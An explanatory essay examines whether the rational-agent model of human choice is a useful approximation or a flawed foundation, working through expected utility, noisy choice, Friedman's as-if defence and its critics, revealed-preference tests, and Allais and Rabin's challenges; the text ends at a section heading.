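# The Rational-Agent Model of Human Behaviour: Useful Approximation or Flawed Foundation

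## The rational-agent model, its corrections and the comparison with epicycles

The rational-agent model describes a person as choosing the option that best serves a stable set of objectives, given what the person believes. Economists use it to study prices, taxes and saving, and political scientists, sociologists, philosophers and some AI researchers work with versions of it. The agent in its most demanding form is *homo economicus*, or economic man, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to calculate which is best. The idea goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who in 1844 described a hypothetical individual pursuing his own interest. William Stanley Jevons gave the consumer a mathematical form in 1871, and Frank Knight added perfect foresight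 in 1921. No real person fits the description, and the disagreement is about how much that matters.

### One decision about saving

Suppose a worker has $300 left each month after rent, food and bills, and must decide whether to save it or spend it. Her objectives are the things she wants for their own sake, such as comfort now and security later. Her beliefs include how likely she thinks it is that she will lose her job next year. Her constraints are the limits on what she can do: she cannot save $600 a month, however much she might like to. A utility function turns the objectives into numbers, with a higher number for an outcome she prefers. Hers might look like this:

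| | She keeps her job | She loses her job |
|---|---|---|
| She saves $300 a month | 7 | 5 |
| She saves nothing | 10 | 0 |

She does not know which column she will end up in. The usual way to handle this is expected utility: multiply the utility of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, and add up the results. For an option A with possible outcomes o,

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o).

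If she puts the chance of losing her job at 20%, saving has an expected utility of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6 and spending has 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the model predicts that she spends. If she puts the chance at 50%, saving has an expected utility of 6 and spending has 5, so the model predicts that she saves. The two options have equal expected utility at 37.5%. The prediction changes because her beliefs change, while her objectives stay the same.

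The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Raising the worst outcome in the table from 0 to 4 leaves the ranking of the four outcomes unchanged, but at a 50% chance of job loss the expected utility of spending becomes 7, which is higher than that of saving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. It adds that multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, gives an equivalent set of utilities and never changes which option is best.

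Utility is also distinct from money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each further coin is worth less to a person the richer that person already is, so a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper should not. This is one reason to save, since a dollar does more good in a year when income is low. Utilities need not be selfish either. Expected utility theory still applies if the worker is saving for her sister's operation.

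### Thin and thick versions

Nothing so far specifies what the worker wants. A theorist can leave that open or fill it in, and much of the argument about the model depends on which version an author has in mind.

Hechter and Kanazawa (1997), in *Sociological Rational Choice Theory*, call a model thin if it does not specify which goals people pursue and assumes only that their preferences are stable and transitive. Transitive means that someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. A thick model specifies the goals, most commonly wealth, because people can exchange it for many other things.

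A theorist can reconcile a thin model with nearly any behaviour after the fact. If one shopper buys apples and another with the same budget buys oranges, the theorist can say that the first prefers apples and the second oranges. Kanazawa (2021), in *Economics and Epicycles*, therefore calls thin models unfalsifiable. That goes a little too far, since a person who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples does violate the thin model, as he notes, provided that her tastes did not change between choices. But he is right that a thin model by itself does not predict what anyone will buy.

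Thick models do make predictions, but the predictions are often wrong. In industrial economies, children cost their parents more than they bring in, so a model in which parents pursue economic gain has trouble explaining why people still have them. In 1994, Debra Friedman, Hechter and Kanazawa proposed instead that people become parents partly to reduce uncertainty in their lives. This implies that people who face more uncertainty should be more likely to have children, and a first test by Wu in 1996 largely supported it. The repair is typical of the field in that the theorists changed the objectives but kept the assumption that people choose what serves them.

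Thick models can work better for large groups than for individuals. Hechter and Kanazawa point out that private enthusiasms, such as those for Mozart or horse racing, tend to cancel out in a large group, so the common objective drives the total. A model that predicts one worker's savings badly may therefore predict the total savings of a million workers reasonably well. This holds only if the private objectives are scattered at random. If they lean the same way, the error in the total grows with the size of the group.

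### Noisy choice and other corrections

Even a person with clear objectives slips, loses interest or misreads a form. The simplest correction to the model allows for this by assuming that people choose better options more often, but not always. The usual formula makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × utility), where exp is the exponential function and β (beta) is a number, zero or above, that measures how reliably the person picks what is better for her. With two options A and B,

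P(A) = exp(β × U(A)) / (exp(β × U(A)) + exp(β × U(B))).

If A has utility 2 and B has utility 1, a person with β = 0 picks each half the time. At β = 1 she picks A about 73% of the time, and at β = 3 about 95% of the time. As β grows without limit, she becomes the perfect chooser of the original model, which is therefore a special case of the corrected one.

The result depends only on the gap between the utilities, so the worker who faces a 50% chance of job loss, with utilities of 6 for saving and 5 for spending, also makes the better choice 73% of the time at β = 1. Mistakes are more common when the gap is smaller. Even at β = 3, a person facing a gap of 0.1 chooses the better option only 57% of the time. In this model, people err mostly when little is at stake, which seems about right for many everyday choices. But doubling β has the same effect as doubling every utility, so we cannot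 tell from choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

A more serious limit is that the formula never makes the worse of two options the more popular one. If most people in some situation pick the option that the model ranks lower, no value of β will fit, and the theorist must change the utilities, the beliefs or the rule for choosing.

Most people prefer a sure $100 to an even chance of $200 or nothing, yet prefer an even chance of losing $200 or nothing to a sure loss of $100. Someone for whom each extra dollar is worth less than the last should take the sure option both times. Psychologists call this kind of systematic departure from the rational-agent model a bias. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built prospect theory (1979) around this bias and several others. In their theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a starting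 point and respond differently to gains than to losses. Noise and prospect theory are both corrections, meaning terms, parameters or assumptions that people add to a model to fit behaviour it fails to predict.

### A good first approximation: the pendulum

Having to correct a model is no disgrace. Physics students learn early that a pendulum of length L takes a time

T₀ = 2π√(L/g)

to swing out and back, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula does not mention how wide the swing is, and it is wrong. Gravity pulls the bob back with a force proportional to the sine of its angle from the vertical, and the formula replaces the sine with the angle itself, in radians. At 20 degrees the angle is 0.349 and its sine 0.342, so the replacement overstates the pull by about 2% at the end of the swing and by less everywhere else. A pendulum released from 20 degrees therefore takes about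 0.8% longer per swing than the formula predicts.

The exact answer has no simple closed form, but it can be written as a series in the angle θ of release:

T = T₀ × (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …).

At 20 degrees, the first added term increases the pendulum's calculated period by about 0.76% and the next by about 0.005%. Lima and Arun report in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum* that the simple formula's error passes 0.1% at 7 degrees and reaches 15.3% at 90 degrees. With the θ²/16 term, which they credit to Bernoulli in 1749, the error stays within 0.1% up to 41 degrees. *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum* (2007) notes that cutting the series off at any point gives a lower limit on the period, so the direction of the remaining error is also known.

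This is about as good as a first approximation gets, because its errors are small over a known range and successive corrections shrink. The corrections also come from the same equation as the original formula, so the number 1/16 is derived rather than fitted to measured times. Noisy choice already looks different in this respect, since β has to be estimated from the same kind of behaviour that the model is supposed to predict.

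Whether the approximation is good enough still depends on what it is used for. Graber-Mitchell (2018) calculates in *Finding the period of a simple pendulum* that the simple formula for the period is 3.84% off at an amplitude of 45 degrees. That error hardly matters for one swing, but after about 13 swings the calculated pendulum is half a period out of step with the real one.

### Circles on circles

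Critics of the rational-agent model compare it to a different piece of science, the epicycles of Greek astronomy. The planets usually drift eastward against the stars, but from time to time a planet slows down, travels backward for a while and then resumes its course. Greek astronomers, who took the Earth to be at rest, explained this with two circles. The planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves in the same direction around a large circle, the deferent, which encloses the Earth. When the planet is on the outer side of its epicycle, the two motions add up. When it is on the inner side, nearest the Earth, they oppose each other, and the planet appears to go backward there if its motion around the epicycle is the faster of the two.

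Some round numbers, roughly those for Jupiter, show how it works. The deferent has a radius of 10 units, and the centre of the epicycle goes around it once in 12 years, at about 5.2 units a year. The epicycle has a radius of 2 units, and the planet goes around it once a year, at about 12.6 units a year. At its nearest point to the Earth, the planet moves backward at the difference between these speeds, about 7 units a year.

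This geometry was ingenious, and it predicted the positions of the planets well enough for Ptolemy's second-century astronomical treatise, the *Almagest*, to remain in use for more than a thousand years. "Epicycle" became a term of criticism for two reasons. The first is a popular story, which historians of astronomy reject, that astronomers added more circles to fix each new discrepancy until the system became unworkable. The second reason is mathematical and sounder. Enough circles of suitable sizes and speeds can trace practically any path, so a close fit by itself is little evidence that the circles exist. Critics who call a correction an epicycle mean that it rescues a wrong theory without explaining anything new.

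Jason Collins, an economist, makes this accusation in the Works in Progress essay *We don’t have a hundred biases, we have the wrong model* (2022), as does Kanazawa, who describes expected utility as the deferent and prospect theory as the epicycle. Defenders see the model as more like the simple pendulum formula, which has known errors that later work corrects. Both sides agree that people depart from the model, but they disagree about whether the departures are like the pendulum's θ²/16 correction or like Ptolemy's epicycles.

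### Three uses of the model

The *Almagest* could predict Jupiter's position, even though it wrongly had the Sun and planets moving around the Earth. A model of human choice can likewise serve one purpose well and another badly, and people use the rational-agent model for at least three.

One use of the rational-agent model is to predict behaviour. A finance ministry may want to know how much more people will save if it cuts the tax on interest. The model is good enough for this if it gets the total about right, even if nobody multiplies utilities by probabilities in their head.

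Another is to explain behaviour, in this case why the worker saves so little. For this, the parts of the model have to correspond to something real in the worker or her circumstances. Corrections can make explanation harder. Works in Progress lists loss aversion, present bias, overconfidence and several other biases that might affect how much someone saves for retirement. Some of them have opposite effects, so one or another will fit whatever the person does.

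The remaining use is to infer what people want from what they choose. Suppose the worker saves nothing. She may have the utilities in the table and think her job is fairly safe. She may expect a 50% chance of losing it but mind the prospect less than the table implies. Or she may have the utilities in the table, expect a 50% chance of job loss, and have chosen by mistake, which the noisy-choice formula gives a probability of 27% when β = 1. Her choice is the same in all three cases, but an adviser who wanted to help her would do something different in each. AI researchers face the same difficulty when they design systems to learn a person's objectives, often called a reward function, from the person's behaviour. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) urges designers not to assume that the people their machines deal with are perfectly rational. Inferring objectives is probably the hardest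 of the three uses, because nobody can look up a person's objectives to check the inference, as they can check a forecast of savings against actual savings.

Philosophers also use expected utility as a standard for how people *ought* to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory's faulty predictions do not settle whether it is a good standard.

### Four positions

The replies to the critics, and the critics' own proposals, fall into four broad positions.

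People who favour keeping the rational-agent model judge it by how well it predicts, especially for markets and other large groups. They argue that errors about individuals do not refute a theory of collective outcomes.

One option is to keep the rational-agent model as the base and amend it with a few general corrections, such as prospect theory. Richard Thaler, one of the founders of behavioural economics, also starts from the model. In a passage that Kanazawa quotes, he calls theories of rational actors "useful as starting points for more realistic models". But Works in Progress reports that he expects a multitude of theories and variations to follow, not just a few.

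Resource rationality corrects the model by including the effort that thinking takes. On this view, people do the best they can with limited time, attention and computing power, so much of what looks like bias may be a sensible way to save effort.

Collins and Kanazawa would replace the rational-agent model because they hold that no set of corrections can fix a wrong foundation. Both look to evolutionary biology for a new one, and Collins would also draw on computer science.

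## The case for using the model as it stands

Economists who keep the rational-agent model argue that critics who want to replace it must offer an alternative that predicts better. They rarely claim that people are always rational. Milton Friedman, a Chicago economist, gave the best-known version of their defence in a 1953 essay, "The Methodology of Positive Economics".

### Friedman's argument

Friedman argues that the purpose of a theory is to predict things that nobody has yet observed. He thinks economists should judge a theory only by how well it predicts the class of phenomena it was built for. A theory of how firms set prices should predict the prices correctly, but it need not predict how managers would say they set them. Friedman compares surveying managers about this to asking octogenarians how they came to live so long.

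Friedman's next premise is that every useful theory leaves things out. A dropped body falls a distance of ½gt² in t seconds only in a vacuum, and air at sea level exerts a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman says it is foolish to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero without specifying a purpose. Comparing the formula with actual falls shows that it is close enough for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather. He concludes that nobody can test the realism of an assumption separately, because asking whether it is close enough to the truth for some purpose means asking whether the theory's predictions are accurate enough for that purpose.

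Friedman gives the example of an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could solve them instantly. Nobody believes that he does, but the hypothesis would still predict his shots well, because a player who could not somehow reach roughly the same result would not be an expert. Friedman argues that firms likewise behave as if they calculated the price and output that bring the highest expected return. Economists call this an as-if model because it describes only behaviour, not the calculation behind it.

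Friedman argues that selection makes firms behave this way even if their managers do not make the calculations. A firm whose decisions come close to the best ones prospers and expands, whether it got there by calculation, habit or luck, while other firms lose resources. Armen Alchian had made a similar argument in 1950. Friedman gives more weight to the many times economists had applied the hypothesis to practical problems without it failing. He admits that this record is scattered and very hard to document. That is a real weakness in an argument that rests entirely on predictive success, since a theory can also last a long time in a profession because nobody tests it hard.

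On this argument, evidence that managers or shoppers do not calculate counts against the model only if the critic also has a theory that predicts better over as wide a range of phenomena.

Readers have interpreted the essay in different ways. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki describes it as a mix of ambiguous and inconsistent ideas from which people can assemble several methodological positions. Most objections are to a strong reading, in which the truth of the assumptions never matters as long as the predictions succeed. Hardly anyone would dispute the milder claim that assumptions need only be good enough for the purpose.

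### Simon's objection and the used car

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on decision-making, answered Friedman at a meeting of the American Economic Association in 1962. Simon (1963), in *Problems of Methodology*, breaks the theory of the firm into three propositions: businessmen want to maximise profits (X), they can and do work out which action achieves this (Y), and prices and quantities therefore settle at the levels that maximise firms' profits (Z). Friedman's defence is that X and Y may be false so long as Z is true.

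Simon replied that nobody had ever observed that firms' prices and output are at the levels that maximise profit. To check this, an economist would have to work out a firm's best possible price and output, which is no easier for the economist than for the firm. Researchers can, however, directly study whether businesspeople want to maximise profit and whether they can and do make the calculations needed. Simon thought the evidence against the second claim was overwhelming. He also thought that appealing to market selection did not help, because nobody can tell which surviving firms maximise profit.

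This is slightly unfair to Friedman, since economists can test some consequences of Z without knowing any firm's best price. The theory implies, for example, that a tax on cigarettes will normally raise their price and reduce sales. But much less demanding theories have the same consequences.

Selection also has limits. It rewards a firm for doing better than its rivals, all of which may fall well short of the best possible performance. And it works on firms because they can go bankrupt. A worker who saves too little for retirement will be poorer in old age, but she won't be replaced by a thriftier worker.

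Simon wanted to replace Friedman's principle with continuity of approximation, which holds that if real conditions are close enough to a theory's assumptions, its conclusions will be close to correct. The simple pendulum formula meets this standard well, since anyone can measure the angle beforehand and calculate the error. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how far a manager is from being a perfect calculator, or to calculate the resulting error in the predicted price. Friedman held that a statement of where a hypothesis works is an essential part of the hypothesis. But if the assumptions are no guide to where it works, economists have only its past record to go on, which is least useful in a new situation.

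The philosopher Daniel Hausman pressed this point in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992) by comparing a model to a used car. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, but a test drive is not the only way to judge one, because it covers a tiny part of the driving that the buyer will do. A mechanic who looks at the engine learns something about the rest, especially if the buyer plans to use the car in new conditions. Hausman accepts that some false assumptions are harmless, as a broken air conditioner is harmless in Alaska, but someone has to examine the assumptions to know which ones are.

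In the 1960s many economists thought a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had tended to move in opposite directions. Friedman argued in his 1967 presidential address to the American Economic Association that this relation, the Phillips curve, would break down once workers came to expect the inflation and bargained for higher wages. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. Picchio argues in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* that Friedman's opponents could have used the rules of his 1953 essay against him. Friedman was right about the Phillips curve because he had asked whether its assumptions about workers were believable.

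### Demand curves and markets without rational people

A defender can argue that the model describes only aggregate behaviour. Some individual errors cancel out in large groups, as Hechter and Kanazawa argued about private enthusiasms. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that one of the central predictions of economics, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, requires hardly any rationality.

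Becker considered two kinds of irrational shopper, which Peck (2004) describes as inert and random in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and the Becker Irrationality Argument*. Inert shoppers try to keep buying what they bought before. If the price of apples rises, those who used to spend nearly everything on apples can no longer afford their old basket and have to cut back, so total purchases of apples fall. Random shoppers spend their whole budget, with every way of dividing it equally likely.

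Suppose each random shopper has $100 to divide between apples and other things. The average share that goes on apples is one half. At $1 an apple, the average shopper therefore buys 50 apples, and at $2 she buys 25. In general, if the average share is a, the budget is I and the price is p,

average number of apples = a × I / p,

which falls as p rises. Peck (2006) points out that the shares need not be evenly spread for this to work, since only their average enters the formula, and that the result is exactly the demand of a single rational consumer who always spends the fraction a on apples. The shares must not drift upward with the price, but that is a fairly weak condition.

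Individual shoppers do not always follow this average pattern. If a shopper spends a new random share of her budget on apples each week, then about a quarter of the time she will buy more apples after the price doubles.

Becker's result supports using the model for market demand, because the prediction holds even if the assumption of rationality is badly wrong. It also removes one of the best reasons for believing that assumption, since demand slopes downward whether buyers choose rationally or at random. In a passage that Fresh Economic Thinking quotes, Becker attributes such demand curves to "a general principle which includes a wide class of irrational behavior as well". The difference between rational and random choice matters a great deal when economists use demand curves to measure how much buyers benefit from a purchase, because the curve shows what apples are worth to buyers if they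 choose rationally, but only how much money they have if they choose at random.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, extended the idea from demand curves to whole markets. They studied the double auction, in which buyers can call out bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid and an asking price meet. They replaced the human traders with programs that named prices at random, with the one restriction that a buyer could not pay more than the item was worth to it and a seller could not accept less than its cost. With this restriction, the programs achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

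A small example makes this less mysterious. Suppose an item is worth $10 to one buyer and $3 to another, while one seller can supply it at a cost of $4 and another at a cost of $12. Only the $10 buyer and the $4 seller can both benefit from a trade, which creates a total gain of $6. If nobody may trade at a loss, no other trade can happen, so the traders will get the full $6 however foolishly they bid, as long as they keep bidding. Without that restriction, the $3 buyer might buy from the $12 seller, and together they would lose $9.

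Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that Gode and Sunder drew the wrong lesson. Gode and Sunder called their restriction a budget constraint and credited the high efficiency to the rules of the market. But a budget constraint only stops a buyer from bidding more money than she has, while their restriction stopped her from bidding more than the item was worth to her. No auctioneer could enforce such a rule, because he does not know what the item is worth to her. The restriction is a small piece of rational behaviour, and when Gode and Sunder removed it, efficiency fell.

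Gjerstad and Shachat also found that prices among the random traders never settled. The standard deviation of prices within a typical trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in markets with human traders. It was 1.74 in a model whose traders learn from earlier bids and sales what others are likely to accept. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* adds that the efficiency depends on letting the traders draw fresh random prices. Without these redraws, refusing to trade at a loss is no longer enough to produce it, and both learning and the rules of the market make a large difference.

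These criticisms seem right to me as far as prices go. Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, accepts that some market outcomes depend on the traders' intelligence and others do not.

This result only partly supports the model. Markets can be efficient even when traders barely think, so a market's efficiency is poor evidence that its traders think well. Anyone who wants to predict the path of prices also has to make some assumption about how traders learn.

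### What experience does to a bias

Some markets work even when traders act at random, and John List's *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003) suggests that markets can also make people more rational. List studied the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more highly once one owns it. At a sports memorabilia show, he gave each participant one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and then offered to swap it for the other.

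Participants received their items at random, so about half should have held the one they liked less and accepted the swap. Roughly 45% of professional dealers swapped, close to the rational-agent model's prediction, but fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors did. Visitors who were frequent traders behaved more like the dealers.

Dealers might be people who never had the bias, since someone who hates parting with things would make a poor dealer. List addressed this problem in a 2011 experiment by inducing some people to trade more than they otherwise would have, and he again found that experience reduced the bias. The evidence therefore favours real learning, at least for this bias and this kind of good.

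This helps defenders show where the model should work, as Friedman's critics had asked them to do. It should do best where people often make the same sort of choice and soon learn the result. It should do worse for decisions about retirement saving, house purchases and careers, which most people make only a few times in their lives. The ordinary visitors did not behave as the model predicts, and in most of life people like them outnumber people like the dealers.

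### Mindless economics and Camerer's reply

By the early 2000s some economists were using brain scans as well as experiments to criticise the model. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, which circulated for several years before it was published in 2008. Friedman had allowed that the assumptions of economics describe people falsely, but argued that this does no harm. Gul and Pesendorfer instead deny that the model describes anyone's mind. On their account, saying that a shopper maximises utility means only that her choices fit a certain pattern. Only choices can therefore count as evidence for or against the model, and a brain scan cannot contradict it.

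In "The Case for Mindless Economics", Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer accept that economists may borrow ideas from psychology or anywhere else, provided they test the resulting models on choices. They object to critics who treat the economist as a therapist whose job is to find out what would make people happy and steer them toward it. In standard economics, economists take people's objectives as given and study how institutions serve those objectives.

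Colin Camerer replied in *The Case for Mindful Economics*, in the same volume, that information about how people decide is useful even to an economist who cares only about predicting choices, because it can improve those predictions. Economists once treated the firm as a single agent that turned inputs into profit, and they learned a good deal when they began to study the managers, workers and contracts inside it. Camerer expects the same from looking inside the person. He and George Loewenstein had earlier gone further, judging a theory by "the accuracy with which it identifies the actual causes of behavior". Moscati (2023) quotes this passage in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* and argues that behavioural economists' own models do not meet that test.

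In an experiment by Eric Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), two players bargained over $5. If the second player rejected the first offer, the sum fell to $2.50 and she made the next offer. If the first player rejected that, it fell to $1.25 and he made the last offer. Selfish players who reason back from the end should agree at once on $1.25 for the second player, but the average first offer was about $2. Generosity could explain this, and so could a failure to think ahead. Players had to open boxes on a computer screen to see the amounts, and some never opened the boxes for the later rounds, so they cannot have been reasoning back from those amounts.

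Gul and Pesendorfer can fairly reply that if the two explanations differ in any way that matters to economics, they will lead to different choices somewhere, for instance when people bargain with a computer and have no reason to be generous. An economist can then run that experiment and ignore the boxes. But someone has to think of the right experiment, and often there is no time or money to run it before a government adopts a policy. Data on how people decide are most useful then. The purely choice-based view is also weakest when the adviser needs to know whether the worker who saves nothing has made a mistake, because it hardly allows for mistakes.

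### How consistent people's choices are

If the model is only a claim about patterns of choice, economists can test this thin version without assuming anything about what a person wants. Suppose a shopper spends $20 a week on apples and bread. In the first week apples cost $1 each and loaves $2, and she buys basket A. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys basket B.

| | Apples | Loaves | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
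|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket A | 4 | 8 | $20 | $16 |
| Basket B | 8 | 4 | $16 | $20 |

In week 1 she chose A although she could have had B and kept $4. In week 2 she chose B although she could have had A and kept $4. If her tastes stayed the same and she prefers more to less, no utility function can explain both choices.

The general rule covers chains of choices as well as pairs. A person directly reveals a preference for A over B if she buys A when B costs no more. She reveals it indirectly if a chain of such choices links A to B, as when she reveals a preference for A over C and for C over B. If she has revealed a preference for A over B in either way, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that she never buy B when A costs strictly less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when the choices could have come from maximising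 some utility function that rises with the quantities bought.

A single slip is enough to fail the test, so economists also measure how bad the failure is. Afriat's index measures how far they would have to shrink the person's budgets before the contradictions disappear, and a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. In the example, she can no longer afford B in week 1, or A in week 2, once her budget falls below $16. That is 80% of $20, so her index is 0.8, and one can think of her as wasting up to a fifth of her money. Had she bought 6 apples and 7 loaves in the first week and 7 apples and 6 loaves in the second, she would still have contradicted herself, but her index would have been 0.95.

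In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave a test of this kind to 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. Each person divided a budget between two accounts at given prices 25 times, knowing that the computer would pay out one of the two, each with equal probability. The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's contradictions. Younger, richer and better-educated people were more consistent on average. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth, and the relation held after the researchers accounted for income, education and several other differences.

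Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) had complained in *As-If Behavioral Economics* that economists had almost no evidence that inconsistent people end up poorer, sicker or less happy. Choi and colleagues supplied some by linking consistency with wealth. But this is a correlation, and wealthier people may just have more practice with financial choices or more patience with a task on a screen.

Whether 0.88 is a high score depends on how hard the test is, which economists judge by using Becker's random shopper. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that use this shopper as the alternative to rational choice. The two budgets in the table make a weak test, because a random shopper contradicts herself only if she picks from the wrong third of the possible baskets in both weeks, which happens one time in nine. With 25 budgets there are 300 pairs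 to compare, and a random shopper will almost certainly contradict herself somewhere. Choi's participants scored well above random choosers, but their average was below 0.95, which Hal Varian, who developed many of these methods, once suggested as a reasonable threshold.

Purchases in shops are often an easier test of consistency than laboratory choices. A household whose income rises from year to year can afford everything it bought before and more, so its choices have few chances to conflict. Still, Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum found many violations in records of household food purchases in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011). They measured how much money a trader could extract from an inconsistent shopper. Suppose she buys A for $20 in week 1, when B costs $16, and B for $20 in week 2, when A costs $16. A trader who bought each item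 in the week it cost $16 and sold it to her for $20 in the other would make $8 on her $40. For most of the violations in the records the sum was small, and the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational and the data contained errors.

Later work suggests that consistency is partly a skill. In 2018, Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues reported in *Science* on a programme in Malawi that gave some schoolgirls a year of financial support for their education. Four years later, those girls made more consistent choices than girls who had not received the support. Because the recipients were chosen at random, this is stronger evidence of causation than the Dutch correlation.

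People can score highly and still make bad decisions. A participant in the Dutch experiment who always put everything into the first account would get a perfect 1, even though she could have had a larger prize at the same odds whenever the second account was cheaper. Expected utility theory rules out such choices and is stricter in other ways too. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2023), Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito tested this stricter standard on data from three large experiments and found that many people's choices fitted some utility function but not expected utility.

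## The case for adding a few general corrections

People who violate expected utility theory tend to violate it in the same direction, which random error cannot explain. Economists who want to amend the rational-agent model therefore look for a few changes they can apply everywhere, and they keep the rest of the model.

### Choices that no utility function explains

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that expected utility theory cannot accommodate. In the usual dollar version, someone chooses an option, which sets the prize for each of 100 numbered tickets, and then draws one ticket.

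| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | nothing | $5 million |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | nothing | $5 million |

Many people choose A over B because a sure $1 million is hard to give up. Many of them also choose D over C, because an 11% chance feels much like a 10% chance and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million.

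Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under A as under B, so they cannot affect that choice. Choosing A therefore implies that

0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million) + 0.01 × U($0).

Tickets 1 to 89 also pay the same under C as under D. On the other 11 tickets, C pays the same as A, and D pays the same as B. Choosing D therefore implies the reverse inequality. The two inequalities cannot both hold, whatever utilities the person attaches to the three prizes.

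Kahneman and Tversky found the pattern with much smaller sums in 1979. Of their participants, 82% preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for sure to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400.

A defender can say that winning nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than winning nothing otherwise, because of the regret. Giving that outcome a lower utility removes the contradiction. But a theorist who may redescribe outcomes after seeing the choices can remove any contradiction, so a theory defended this way loses most of its predictions.

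Another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems is harder to defend as a matter of taste. Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, uses it to answer people who think that errors wash out. Participants made two choices, knowing that both would count:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

In the first choice, 84% took the sure gain, and in the second, 87% took the gamble. Together, these popular answers amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular answers amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every case. When the experimenters offered another group the two combinations already added up, everyone picked the better one. People's choices therefore depended on how the experimenters worded the problem, which a utility function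 over final amounts of money cannot account for.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

In expected utility theory, people dislike risk only because an extra dollar is worth less to them when they are richer. Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that this cannot be why people refuse small bets. Many people would refuse an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110. If a woman would refuse that bet however rich or poor she was, and she maximises expected utility, she must also refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum, however large.

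The proof needs only arithmetic. Let one unit be the utility she would lose if she lost $100 from her present wealth.

Start with the gains. She refuses the bet, so the next $110 is worth at most 1 unit to her. Now suppose she already had that $110. She would still refuse the bet, so the $110 after that is worth no more than the $100 she would then stand to lose. That $100 is the top part of the $110 she has just gained, and later dollars are never worth more than earlier ones, so it is worth at most 100/110, or 10/11, of a unit. Each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 of the one before. All the money she could ever win is therefore worth at most

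1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

Now take the losses. The first $100 she loses costs her 1 unit and the next $100 at least as much, so losing $200 costs at least 2 units. Suppose she has lost that $200. She would still refuse the bet, so the next $100 down is worth at least as much to her as the $110 just above her. Those 110 dollars are worth at least as much apiece as the first hundred she lost, so together they are worth at least 1.1 units. The second $200 therefore costs her at least 2.2 units, and each further $200 at least 1.1 times the one before. Losing $1,000 costs her at least

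2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) = 12.2 units.

Since 12.2 is more than 11, no prize can make up for an equal chance of losing $1,000.

The argument's only assumptions about the utility function are that more money is better and that later dollars are worth no more than earlier ones. It also assumes that she would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, and a defender might object that nobody knows what she would do as a millionaire. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, shows that a weaker assumption gives results nearly as strange. Someone who refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000 must, at $340,000, also refuse an even bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670.

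Another reply is that utility might depend on income rather than wealth. Thaler answers that this requires a theory of what counts as income. Lifetime income is the same as wealth, while daily income gives very different predictions. An economist who measures utility from today's starting point has already adopted prospect theory's main change.

The economist Paul Samuelson came close to Rabin's conclusion in 1963. A colleague had refused a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or win $200 but would take a hundred of them. Samuelson proved that, under expected utility theory, anyone who would refuse the single bet over a wide enough range of wealth must also refuse the hundred, and he concluded that his colleague was making a mistake. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money. Rabin thinks Samuelson should have blamed the theory instead. He objects to how widely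 economists apply it, but still considers it adequate for many purposes, such as explaining why people insure against very large losses.

### Prospect theory in numbers
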